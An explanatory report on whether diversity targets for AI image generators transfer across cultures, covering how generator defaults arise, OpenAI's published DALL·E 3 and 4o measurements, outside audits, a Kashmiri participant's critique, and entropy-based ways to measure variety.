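# Do diversity targets for AI-generated images transfer across cultures?

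## How image generators choose whom to show

A text-to-image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E and its successors inside ChatGPT, Google's Gemini image models, Midjourney, and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion family. Prompts usually leave most of the picture open. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open who should appear, as "a doctor" does by giving only an occupation. A generator's default is what it shows when the prompt leaves a feature open.

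Researchers have found for several years that image generators tend to show a narrow range of people by default. Some developers have responded by setting diversity targets, which are rules or goals for which kinds of people should appear across a generator's pictures and how often. Every target depends on an idea of who is missing, and that idea may not apply in another culture. For example, East Asian faces add variety to pictures for an audience in Texas but very little for an audience in Seoul. Whether a target works across cultures depends partly on how generators choose whom to show by default.

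### From request to picture

The prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's published account of that model's risks and safeguards. In ChatGPT, a language model (GPT-4 at the time) read the request alongside a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the user does not see. It then wrote a fuller description for the image model, adding details the user never mentioned. This automatic rewriting is called prompt revision.

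The image model then turns the description into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and produces a picture to match. DALL·E is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. The generator that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025), meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before.

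*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes how images are generated in systems where a language model handles the text. The user's prompt u and the system prompt s produce an embedding e = f(u; s), and the picture is x = g(e, ε), where ε is random noise. Since u doesn't mention the veterinarian's age or sex, these have to come from s, from what training has built into f and g, or from chance, which only picks among outcomes that the prompts and training have made likely. Repeating the request changes only ε, so a hundred repetitions can return rather similar people.

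An image generator has to fill in details that the prompt leaves out. A portrait of a veterinarian has to show a face of some apparent age, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The same goes for sex, skin tone and dress. The background also places the picture somewhere in the world. The word "veterinarian" fits both a person in a white coat in a tiled surgery and a person in rubber boots beside a water buffalo.

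Park and colleagues compared eight models, four of which use a language model to read the prompt, on 1,024 prompts built up from occupations. Those four produced more lopsided mixes of people. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the embeddings of neutral occupations leaned less toward one gender. They also decoded embeddings back into words, found gendered terms that no user had written, and compared these with the finished pictures. The two matched in demographic attributes 64% of the time. That figure is modest, since guessing would match sex alone about half the time, but it suggests that the text stage partly determines who appears before the model starts making the image.

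### Where the defaults come from

Image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. The best-studied collections are the public ones from LAION, a German non-profit, which the developers of Stable Diffusion used. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used machine labelling to classify nearly 200 million human figures in one of these collections. About 42% looked male and 35% female. Roughly 28% were labelled white, four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half of the figures had no usable cue about race.

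The team then tested whether the imbalance carries over to generated images. For many words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they collected the captions containing the word, kept those whose images showed only men or only women, and calculated the share of women. They also had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate about 100 images for each word. In a linear fit, the share of women in the data accounted for roughly 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the output. This is good evidence that gender defaults come largely from the data. The results for race, which matters more to most disputes about diversity targets, were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not white.

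Captions also shape defaults. Girrbach and colleagues found that White people were associated with generic topics such as pregnancy, ageing and flowers, whereas Southeast Asian people were associated with Buddhism, markets and the ball game sepak takraw. A model trained on such pairs has many examples of Southeast Asian people in "Southeast Asian" scenes and far fewer of, say, a Southeast Asian veterinarian. Web captions are also sloppy. Aditya Ramesh and his co-authors at OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on detailed machine-written captions instead, and the model followed prompts more reliably. That helps users who specify whom to show, but has no obvious benefit when the prompt leaves this open.

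*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) compared nearly 80,000 faces from the English and multilingual parts of a larger LAION collection and found that captions in more languages did little to widen the range of faces. Both parts were 50–60% White, mostly male, and concentrated between the ages of 20 and 39. The multilingual part was slightly more varied by race and slightly more male.

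### Four places to intervene

Developers who want to change these defaults can start with the training data. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists resampling the data and adding counterfactual examples among earlier published methods. Filters meant for other purposes can also affect whom a model shows. OpenAI removed sexual imagery from DALL·E's training data, which also made the model less likely to generate women, because women appear disproportionately in the images such filters catch. The company loosened the filter for DALL·E 3.

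Another option is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Researchers have added training objectives and extra modules aimed at particular attributes. These changes are part of the model, so they apply to every user, wherever they live.

Prompt revision changes the text the model receives rather than the model itself, so it is quick and easy to adjust. Park and colleagues built a version called FairPro, in which the language model identifies stereotyped ways of completing the user's prompt, then writes new instructions for that prompt. The instructions keep whatever the user specified ("a female data engineer" stays female) and vary the rest. The method reduced skew with little loss of accuracy to the prompt, and took between 1.05 and 1.23 times the usual computation. Park and colleagues measured skew as distance from a uniform distribution, which implies a diversity target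 of equal shares for every category, but few countries have ethnic groups of equal size.

Finally, a developer can filter finished pictures, or generate several and choose among them. OpenAI ran classifiers over DALL·E 3's output and still checks each image before showing it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), but it does this to block pictures that break its content rules. Checking pictures one at a time works for that purpose but is poorly suited to diversity, because a lack of variety in portraits of veterinarians, for example, only shows across many portraits. A selection step for diversity would have to work on batches.

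### The DALL·E 3 example

OpenAI had already tried a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that name no race or gender. The technique, announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI described its method for DALL·E 3 in more detail. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to look white, young and female, and OpenAI noticed a Western point of view more generally. It then tuned the instructions for ChatGPT's prompt revision so that the rewritten prompts would describe more varied people when the user hadn't specified whom to show. The DALL·E 3 system card shows a row of veterinarians generated before the tuning above a row generated after it.

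The card does not include the instructions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduced a text that users had extracted from ChatGPT. It includes a default instruction for the language model to write four captions that are "as diverse as possible". Different accounts produced the same text, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

OpenAI scored six versions of the set-up, with and without a second rewriting by another language model:

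| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks representing the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the company warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. From the card's explanation, they appear to measure whether the rewritten prompts add gender and race where they should, and in what proportions, rather than what the finished pictures show. Tuning the instructions raised the score by a fairly small 3.2 points, to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step gained another 11 to 13 points, but OpenAI launched without it, citing delay, performance and user experience.

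The launched system looks better in an outside comparison. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, had five models draw people in 151 occupations from English and German prompts, then sorted the faces with a classifier. DALL·E 3 was the only model for which white faces made up less than half of the total in both languages, at 43% in English and 46% in German. The others ranged from 68% to 91% in English. The study can't isolate the effect of prompt revision, since the models also differ in their training. It does show that defaults shift with the language of the prompt, as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium went from 68% white faces in English to 97% in German.

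OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, carry its own biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that aren't human. In one example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a fantasy about tiny potato kings. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man. Attributes could also spread from one person to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him looked similar, but this did not happen when the word was "African".

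OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that its choice of defaults may not match "the demographic makeup of every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

### Defaults in 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt, searching the web if needed, before the picture appears, so the text stage may now add more of the details a prompt leaves out than it did in 2023. Neither that card nor the one for Images 2.5 reports any measure of who appears in the pictures, so the evidence on current defaults comes from outside OpenAI.

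The cleanest test is Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in late January. Balestri used four prompts that specify almost nothing ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic") and ran each one 400 times per model, for 3,200 pictures. Software estimated the sex, race and age of each face. It classified 96.4% of the faces as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT), and it classified none of the faces in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

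Of the people Gemini depicted, 93.7% were women, while 70.6% of GPT's were men. GPT's results also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". Both models tended to depict young adults, with average ages of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Balestri suggests that Gemini's female default may be an over-correction by developers trying to counter male-dominated training data, but the audit could not test this.

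The figure for race is uncertain. Balestri's classifier, DeepFace, is only 68% accurate on a standard set of faces labelled by race, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report, and Girrbach and colleagues found that human annotators often disagree about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Balestri also measured skin tone directly, after correcting for lighting. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest), around nine in ten of GPT's people were type I or II. Gemini's people were darker, with more than half at type III for the prompt "a person", though makeup may explain some of that. The evidence that both models showed almost no dark-skinned people is therefore strong, but "96% white" probably makes Gemini's output sound more uniform than it was.

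Balestri accessed both models through their APIs rather than the consumer apps, where a company can revise a user's prompt before it reaches the generator. People using ChatGPT or the Gemini app might therefore have seen different results.

Later audits point in the same direction, though they are not directly comparable. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% of the people looked male. The male share barely changed between the first two versions, rose to 81% in the third and fell to 70% in the fourth. The white share rose from 57% to 62% over the four versions. Classification software labelled 0.7% of all the people as Indian, although India is the most populous country. Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 occupational pictures with no stated gender, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*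 (2026).

Whether numbers like these count as distortion depends on the reference population, which determines whether a group counts as a minority or a majority. Gupta and Brown used American labour statistics, in which women make up 48% of scientists, compared with 1–18% in the pictures. Klassert and colleagues used German employment figures for broad sectors and found that the images did not generally exaggerate the real imbalance. The two studies also tested different models and grouped occupations differently, so the choice of reference population explains only part of the difference between their findings.

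Dai and colleagues tested two newer systems, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), on 1,831 scenes. The two averaged 3.49 and 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly a picture matches a known stereotype. The team had kept only scenes for which another model, Qwen-Image, produced stereotyped pictures, so the averages are not general rates, but they show that the defaults persist across developers. All four models in the study drew a white couple when asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony.

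Specifying the person in the prompt doesn't always override a model's default. In scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests that matched the stereotype and 54% of those that went against it. Dai and colleagues tried to weaken the defaults by rewriting prompts and adjusting the embeddings. The best versions gained up to 9.5 points on a combined score for bias and accuracy to the prompt when the researchers supplied the exact stereotype a scene evokes, but at most 2.9 points when the system had to look up the stereotype itself.

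## How a diversity target can end up showing the local majority

For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, four Google researchers (Qadri, Díaz et al., 2025) asked people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. One participant, a woman in Kashmir, gave the clearest description of variety turning into sameness.

Of the 37 participants, 15 came from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The team wanted a varied group rather than a statistical sample, and relied on research partners in each country for advice on which social differences mattered there. It therefore defined minorities separately for each country. It counted Hindus as a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India, and Muslims as a minority in Sri Lanka but not in Pakistan.

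Participants first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event. One prompt placed Punjabi women outside a well-known mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated pictures from these prompts and gave each participant a personal collection. Participants then commented individually on whether each picture represented their cultural experience well. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met in four-hour workshops, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India. There they discussed what they wanted from such pictures, refined prompts with an image generator and talked about the results.

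The participant from Kashmir, IN-15, said that what passes for diversity in the First World "might actually be monotony in my area", and that the same was true of what passes for diversity in the rest of India. She said Western attempts at inclusion often add Muslims, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. If she prompted for a Kashmiri woman, she wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim, not only women in hijabs.

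This testimony comes from one person, IN-15, who was the only participant from Kashmir. Qadri and colleagues do not report how many of her pictures showed hijabs, and they do not claim that their findings generalise to other places. They interpret the pictures as a Western idea of diversity applied out of context, but a stereotype of Kashmiri women could have produced the same result. Her main point holds whatever the cause, because it depends on who lives in Kashmir, which population figures can confirm.

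### From 1% to 96%

The American figure has to come from surveys. The US census has never directly asked people their religion, and Congress banned such questions from the compulsory form in 1976, according to Pew Research Center's *Why the U.S. census doesn’t ask Americans about their religion*. Muslims make up 1% of American adults in Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025). Mohamed (2026), in *25 Years After 9/11, a Portrait of Muslim Americans*, estimates that there are 5.5 million Muslims of all ages, which is more than double the 2007 figure but under 2% of the population.

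India's census does include a question on religion. The official 2011 table, *C-01* (2021), from the Office of the Registrar General & Census Commissioner, breaks the answers down to individual towns. The news magazine Kashmir Life published totals for the regions of the former state of Jammu and Kashmir, and the news site The Quint gives the census figure for Indian adults.

| Reference population | Muslim share | Basis |
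|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | Adults, 2023–24 survey |
| India | 13% | Adults, 2011 census |
| Jammu region | 33% | All ages, 2011 census |
| State of Jammu and Kashmir | 68% | All ages, 2011 census |
| Kashmir region (the Valley) | 96% | All ages, 2011 census |

The census supports IN-15 on religion. It also suggests that tuning a generator for each country, or even each state, wouldn't be enough. Jammu, just south of the Kashmir Valley, is 63% Hindu, so the statewide figure of 68% Muslim describes neither region well.

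The group that would add variety also differs across the Valley. Hindus are usually the largest minority in Muslim-majority districts, but Sikhs are the largest minority in the sub-districts of Tral, Baramulla and Rafiabad.

### Three errors

A diversity target uses the wrong reference population when it treats a local majority as a minority. IN-15 described this error. A developer in California may be right that American pictures show too few Muslims, but adding Muslims to pictures of the Valley, where they are the majority, doesn't make those pictures more diverse.

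Another error is to set a target that sorts people by a feature that matters little in the place depicted. Qadri and colleagues give the example of skin tone. Researchers often use it to score the diversity of generated pictures, assuming that it stands for race and that race divides people everywhere. In many societies other divisions matter more. A generator could meet a skin-tone target for pictures of Kashmiri women and still show every one of them in a hijab.

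The remaining error is to vary the groups but draw all the members of each group alike. IN-15 asked for Muslim women without hijabs, and adding Hindu or Sikh women wouldn't have met that request. A target that counts people only as "Pakistani" would also miss differences that came up in the workshop in Pakistan. A man from Gilgit-Baltistan, in the country's far north, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with contests to see whose egg breaks first. A woman from Gilgit described music and sport instead, and a woman from Punjab had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

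Drawing a group's members alike, which is part of IN-15's complaint, can also be a mistake in the country where the target was written. In the United States, 43% of Muslim women wear a headscarf all the time and about 48% don't cover their hair, according to an older Pew survey cited in NPR's *Lifting The Veil*. ISPU's *Six Facts Key to Understanding American Muslim Women* (2021) puts the share who always wear a visible symbol of their faith at 46%. A generator that uses hijabs to show that women are Muslim therefore leaves out about half of American Muslim women.

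Correcting one error can leave the others in place. If a developer replaced American population figures with Kashmiri ones, the generator would have better figures for how many Muslims to show, but it could still show them all in the same style of dress.

### Three concepts of diversity

It may seem odd that anyone could call a set of near-identical women diverse. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, show how this can happen by separating three meanings of the word. Each applies to a group of people and a set of categories, such as religions:

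- On the egalitarian concept, a group is more diverse the more evenly its members are spread across the categories.
- On the representative concept, a group is more diverse the more closely its mix of categories matches that of a reference population.
- On the normic concept, one category is the presumed norm in a reference population, and a group is more diverse the fewer of its members belong to that category.

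Their example is the 2017 Vaisakhi festival in Vancouver, a Sikh harvest and new year celebration that drew about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. The crowd had almost no egalitarian diversity of religion, since nearly everyone was Sikh. It had representative diversity if the major Sikh sects of North America were there in proportion to their size. It also had normic diversity compared with Canada, where Christians are the presumed norm, because few people in the crowd were Christian. But it had no normic diversity compared with the Sikhs of North America.

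The normic concept best explains the Kashmiri case. In this sense, a group whose members are all of one kind can be as diverse as possible if they all differ from the norm. Even one person can be called "diverse", which makes no sense on the egalitarian concept. A simple normic score is 1 minus the share of the group that fits the norm. If the norm is a non-Muslim American woman, four pictures of Muslim women in hijabs score 1, the maximum, because none of them fits it. In the Valley, if IN-15 is right about which women are dominant there, the same pictures score 0 because all four fit the norm.

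This reversal can happen to any group. Steel and colleagues cite research on nursing students abroad, in which a British student counts as culturally diverse in Sweden, as does a Swedish student in Britain.

The norm doesn't have to be the largest group. Steel and colleagues point out that men can still be the norm in a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men, because of their status. A developer might therefore reasonably defend pictures of Kashmiri Muslims as adding diversity for a national audience, since Muslims are a minority in India as a whole. This defence works best for a prompt such as "an Indian woman". Someone who asks for Kashmiri women has already chosen the smaller population, and adding Muslims does little to show the range of people in it.

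The representative concept wouldn't give IN-15 everything she wanted either. If a generator picked women at random in proportion to the Valley's religious make-up, which is 96.4% Muslim, the chance that all four women in a set would be Muslim is 0.964⁴, or about 86%. Non-Muslim women would appear in only about one set in seven. To include them regularly in small sets, a generator has to show them more often than their share of the population.

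This kind of compromise has precedents. When organisers in British Columbia recruited members of the public to discuss the storage of human tissue for research, they roughly followed census proportions but guaranteed at least two places for First Nations people and at least two for people with genetic or chronic disabilities. Steel and colleagues describe this as a hybrid of the representative and normic concepts. An image generator could similarly take its categories from the place depicted and guarantee the smaller ones a minimum share.

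### An invented rule

A diversity target can succeed in one place and fail in another. Suppose a developer decides that at least a quarter of the women in an image generator's pictures must wear hijabs.

The rule has an understandable purpose in the United States. In a 2026 survey that Mohamed reports, 59% of American Muslims were unhappy with how television and films portray Muslims. Earlier surveys found that visibly Muslim people, including women in headscarves, were especially likely to report discrimination. A developer might hope that pictures of women in hijabs at work or in a supermarket would make them a more familiar sight.

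If 1% of American women are Muslim and about 45% of those always wear a hijab, then roughly one American woman in 200 always wears one. The rule would show these women at about 50 times their share of the population. That is hard to defend as representative, but it does make a small minority visible, which is the rule's purpose.

In the Kashmir Valley, four women in hijabs satisfy the rule, because it sets a minimum of one in four and no maximum. If the generator already draws a hijab for every "Kashmiri woman" prompt, the rule changes nothing. If it draws hijabs on fewer than a quarter of the women, the rule adds more women from the religious majority. Either way, the rule doesn't require a Muslim woman without a hijab, or a Hindu or Sikh woman.

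The outcome depends largely on the words "at least". If the rule required exactly a quarter, three of the four Kashmiri women would have no hijab, and the set would be more varied. But that would be luck, since the developer chose the number with American pictures in mind. The set might also misrepresent how women in the Valley dress, which the census can't settle because it records religion, not clothing.

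In India, software that checked the rule by looking only for covered heads would count many Hindu and Sikh women towards a target meant for Muslims. According to a Pew survey that The Quint cites, 89% of Muslim women there cover their heads outside the home, but so do 86% of Sikh women and 59% of Hindu women. The type of covering varies among and within religions.

### Measuring the variety in a set of pictures

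Shannon entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a set is spread across categories. If p₁ is the share of pictures in the first category, p₂ the share in the second, and so on up to pₙ, the entropy H is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits, and empty categories add nothing to it. For simple cases like the ones below, it equals the average number of yes-or-no questions, asked in the best order, needed to identify the category of a randomly chosen picture.

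Two invented sets each contain four pictures from the Valley. Set A shows four Muslim women in hijabs. Set B shows two Muslim women in hijabs, one Muslim woman without a hijab and one non-Muslim woman, also without a hijab.

Set A has one category with a share of 1. Since log₂ 1 is 0, its entropy is 0 bits, and guessing a picture's category takes no questions. Set B has three categories, with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Someone guessing the category of a picture from set B would first ask whether it shows a Muslim woman in a hijab. Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise they need a second question.

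These scores depend on the categories:

| Categories | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| "South Asian" only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Muslim or non-Muslim | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Hijab or no hijab | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Religion and hijab together | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |

If "South Asian" is the only category, the two sets count as the same. A developer who measured diversity this way would have no reason to prefer set B, even though it contains everyone IN-15 asked for.

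The table also separates variety between groups from variety within them. Religion accounts for 0.81 of the 1.5 bits in set B. The other 0.69 bits come from differences in dress among the Muslim women. Two of the three wear hijabs, so the entropy within that group is 0.92 bits, and the group makes up three-quarters of the set (¾ × 0.92 = 0.69). A target based on religion alone doesn't count those 0.69 bits, so a generator could put all three Muslim women in hijabs and score the same.

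Entropy measures diversity in the egalitarian sense. Following the social scientist Teachman, Steel and colleagues list three properties that such a measure should have. It should be lowest when everyone falls into one category, highest when all the categories have equal shares, and higher for an even split among many categories than among few. Entropy has all three properties, and so does Blau's index, a common alternative in the social sciences. Blau's index is the chance that two random draws from a set, with replacement, belong to different categories. On the local categories, it is 0 for set A and 0.625 for set B.

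Neither measure uses a reference population. A set of pictures from the Valley showing two Hindu women, one Sikh and one Christian would score 1.5 bits for religion while leaving out 96% of the people who live there. Entropy also treats every pair of categories as equally different, unless researchers weight the categories by similarity. It can detect monotony only after someone has chosen suitable categories, and Qadri and colleagues argue that the communities in the pictures should help choose them.

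### When a target does transfer

A diversity target can work in a second place if its axis of difference matters in both places and the group it favours is under-shown in both. A group is under-shown if the generator includes it by default less often than it should. How often it should appear depends on the concept of diversity being used, and might be in proportion to its share of the local population, equally with other groups, or at least a guaranteed minimum.

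The hijab rule fails the second condition. Religion and dress matter to people in both the United States and the Valley, but if IN-15's experience is typical, generators already show plenty of Kashmiri women in hijabs. A skin-tone target might fail the first condition in the Valley if religion and dress matter more to people there than skin tone.

A target for age is more likely to transfer across cultures. Both generators in Balestri's audit tended to show young adults, but every country has many older people, and age matters in some way in every society. A target that called for more older people would probably improve pictures of Kashmir, Texas and Seoul.

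Sex is less straightforward, at least in pictures of people at work. Gupta and Brown, using an American benchmark, and Klassert and colleagues, using a German one, reached different conclusions about whether generators distort the balance of men and women in the workforce. A target for more women could therefore correct a distortion in one country and create one in another, if the aim is to match the actual workforce. If the aim is equal shares, the target would help wherever the generator draws mostly men.

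Even when both conditions hold, only the direction of the target is sure to transfer, because the right amount may differ between places. A minimum share that makes a group visible in one place could be too low to matter in another, or high enough to crowd out everyone else.

A diversity target that works in the Valley may not work in nearby Jammu. Hindus are about 2% of the population in the Valley and 63% in Jammu. If a generator rarely included Hindu women in pictures of the Valley, a target for more of them would add variety there, but in Jammu the same target could fill the pictures with the local majority. Sikhs are under 1% of the population in the Valley and about 3% in Jammu, so a target for Sikh women could work in both places if the generator rarely shows them in either.

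## The case for one worldwide standard

A worldwide standard is a single diversity target that a developer applies to every user and every place. Many prompts, such as "a doctor", don't mention a place, so the developer has no local population to match. The Kashmiri case, which makes a worldwide standard look like a mistake, involved a prompt that named a place.

### Reasons to use the same rule everywhere

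Diversity targets based on the user's location may not suit images that will be used in other countries. A designer in Nairobi might generate a doctor for a leaflet that a charity will hand out in Lima and Oslo, and there is no obvious reason for that doctor to reflect the population of Kenya. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators and noted that it has become cheap to fill advertisements, websites, training materials and stock imagery with people who don't exist.

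Such pictures can also affect how viewers judge real people. In a simulated hiring exercise with 570 American adults, Alvero's team found that seeing AI-generated faces chosen for attractiveness led participants to rate real-looking candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. The experiment tested beauty rather than race or religion, but it suggests that what a picture shows matters to the people who see it as well as to the person who asked for it.

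A single rule is also predictable. Without one, small changes in a prompt's wording can change who appears in the images. Gupta and Brown phrased each of their occupational prompts in five ways and measured how much the share of men varied between phrasings. The standard deviation was 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version of Stable Diffusion they tested and 13.3 in the newest.

A diversity rule that nobody outside the developer can see can depend on how a prompt is worded. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in spring 2024. Prompt revision added the word "diverse" when they asked for "a group of rich people", but nothing similar when they asked for "rich people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures for the "group" prompt showed some variety. The prompt "a successful person" produced 20 young white men in Western business clothes, and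 none of the 20 rewritten prompts had mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

If a developer publishes its target, outsiders can check whether the pictures meet it. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that works this way. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares of each skin tone or the make-up of an occupation worldwide. A language model looks up any figures it needs, records its sources and its confidence in them, and writes a batch of prompts in the right proportions. If the target shares are q₁ to qₖ and the observed shares are p₁ to pₖ, the error is

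(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₖ − qₖ)²

A generator that hits the target exactly scores 0. Across 36 prompts and four older image models, skin tones shifted toward the declared target. This is good evidence that declared targets make auditing possible, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same target. Auditors could also check 200 national targets, though a single target would take far less effort because the same prompts and scoring would work everywhere.

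Leaving defaults alone passes on the imbalance in the training data and can make it worse. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using software that reconstructs sharp pictures from blurry ones. When the training pictures were 80% dogs and 20% cats, one existing method turned 80% of blurry cats into dogs and only 2% of blurry dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, it turned 98% of blurry dogs into cats. If a blurry picture could show either animal, guessing the more common one is most likely to be right, so a method built for accuracy will keep choosing the majority.

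This is only an analogy, because a text-to-image model doesn't reconstruct a real face. But Balestri's audit showed similarly lopsided results for prompts that name neither a race nor a place.

Finally, a worldwide minimum could protect people whom a local target would leave out. If a developer matched each country's images to its population, a group that makes up 1% of that population would rarely appear. A worldwide minimum would apply even if the group was small or unpopular in the user's country.

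These arguments are weaker when a prompt names a place. Baum and Villasenor, who want more variety in images of "successful people", also want street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo to reflect who lives there. A supporter of the worldwide standard could accept this and limit the standard to prompts that don't name a place, but it would then be narrower than "worldwide" suggests.

### How OpenAI's stated goal changed

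OpenAI came closest to announcing a worldwide standard in July 2022, when it introduced a technique to make DALL·E 2 "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind it. It could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The announcement also doesn't say where the users lived. The users judged whether the people in the pictures looked diverse, not whether they resembled the world's population, so a set with no Asian faces could have passed.

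In the DALL·E 3 card of October 2023, OpenAI described the goal more loosely, as reflecting "a broad range of identities and experiences", and gave concerns about bias as its reason. Besides the skew in OpenAI's early trial, the untuned model could return very similar people each time it received the same prompt. OpenAI also warned that the model might reinforce stereotypes or work less well for some groups. The policy covered "groups of individuals" whose make-up the user had not specified, which may explain why the words "a group of" made such a difference in Baum and Villasenor's tests.

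In the same card, OpenAI conceded that its defaults might not match the make-up of any particular region, and its answer was to help users customise the results. Someone who favours a worldwide standard can accept such a mismatch. No country has the same mix of people as the world as a whole, so a target based on the world's population would fail to match every country even if the images met it exactly.

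### What OpenAI measured in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator called 4o image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person", and for groups, such as "three construction workers".

OpenAI reported each category's share of the people shown and two measures of variety. The first, the "frequency of heterogeneous outputs", is the percentage of prompts that produced more than one category in 20 attempts. The second is Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 (no variety) to 1 (equal shares). In each cell below, the DALL·E 3 figure comes first and the 4o figure second.

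| Feature and type of prompt | Share of largest category | Prompts with any variety | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | Male: 86%, 79% | 35%, 46% | 0.17, 0.27 |
| Gender, groups | Male: 61%, 56% | 95%, 100% | 0.82, 0.95 |
| Race, individuals | White: 90%, 67% | 52%, 85% | 0.13, 0.36 |
| Race, groups | White: 81%, 64% | 80%, 100% | 0.27, 0.50 |
| Skin tone, individuals | Light: 90%, 59% | 61%, 96% | 0.18, 0.50 |
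| Skin tone, groups | Light: 88%, 62% | 89%, 100% | 0.26, 0.61 |

The newer generator did better on every measure in the table, but the measure in the middle column is easy to satisfy. A prompt counts as varied even if 19 of its 20 pictures show men and one shows a woman. The result also depends on the number of pictures. If a generator draws a woman 2% of the time, the chance of getting at least one woman is about 33% in 20 pictures and 87% in 100.

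The entropy scores are more informative than the totals. Overall, the people in 4o's images were 79% men and 21% women, which would give an entropy of 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27, probably because it scored each prompt separately and then averaged the scores, and many prompts produced nearly all men or nearly all women. The totals therefore make the images look more mixed than they would to someone repeating a single prompt.

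The racial categories show a more serious problem for anyone who wants to match the world's population. OpenAI used seven: white, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. In pictures of individuals, the Black share rose from 0% to 19%, which accounts for most of the fall in the white share. The combined East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian share fell from 7% to 4% in pictures of individuals and from 13% to 7% in pictures of groups. Roughly half of the world's people live in those regions, so the generator's output moved further from the world's population in this respect even though its entropy improved.

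The DALL·E 3 figures also conflict with other results. Klassert and colleagues found a 43% white share for DALL·E 3 with English occupational prompts, less than half of OpenAI's figure for individuals. OpenAI found in 2023 that the people the model generated tended to be female, but in 2025 it found that 86% of individuals were male. Different prompts, classifiers and settings could explain these gaps. The addendum gives only some of the prompts, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

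OpenAI also checked whether the generator added variety where it would be wrong, as in pictures of America's founding fathers. The people shown had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

By this point, OpenAI was no longer describing a worldwide standard. It wrote that its data didn't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race, and that it eventually wanted to make the results of underspecified prompts more local to each user. Until then, it planned to use entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as key measures of progress on gender.

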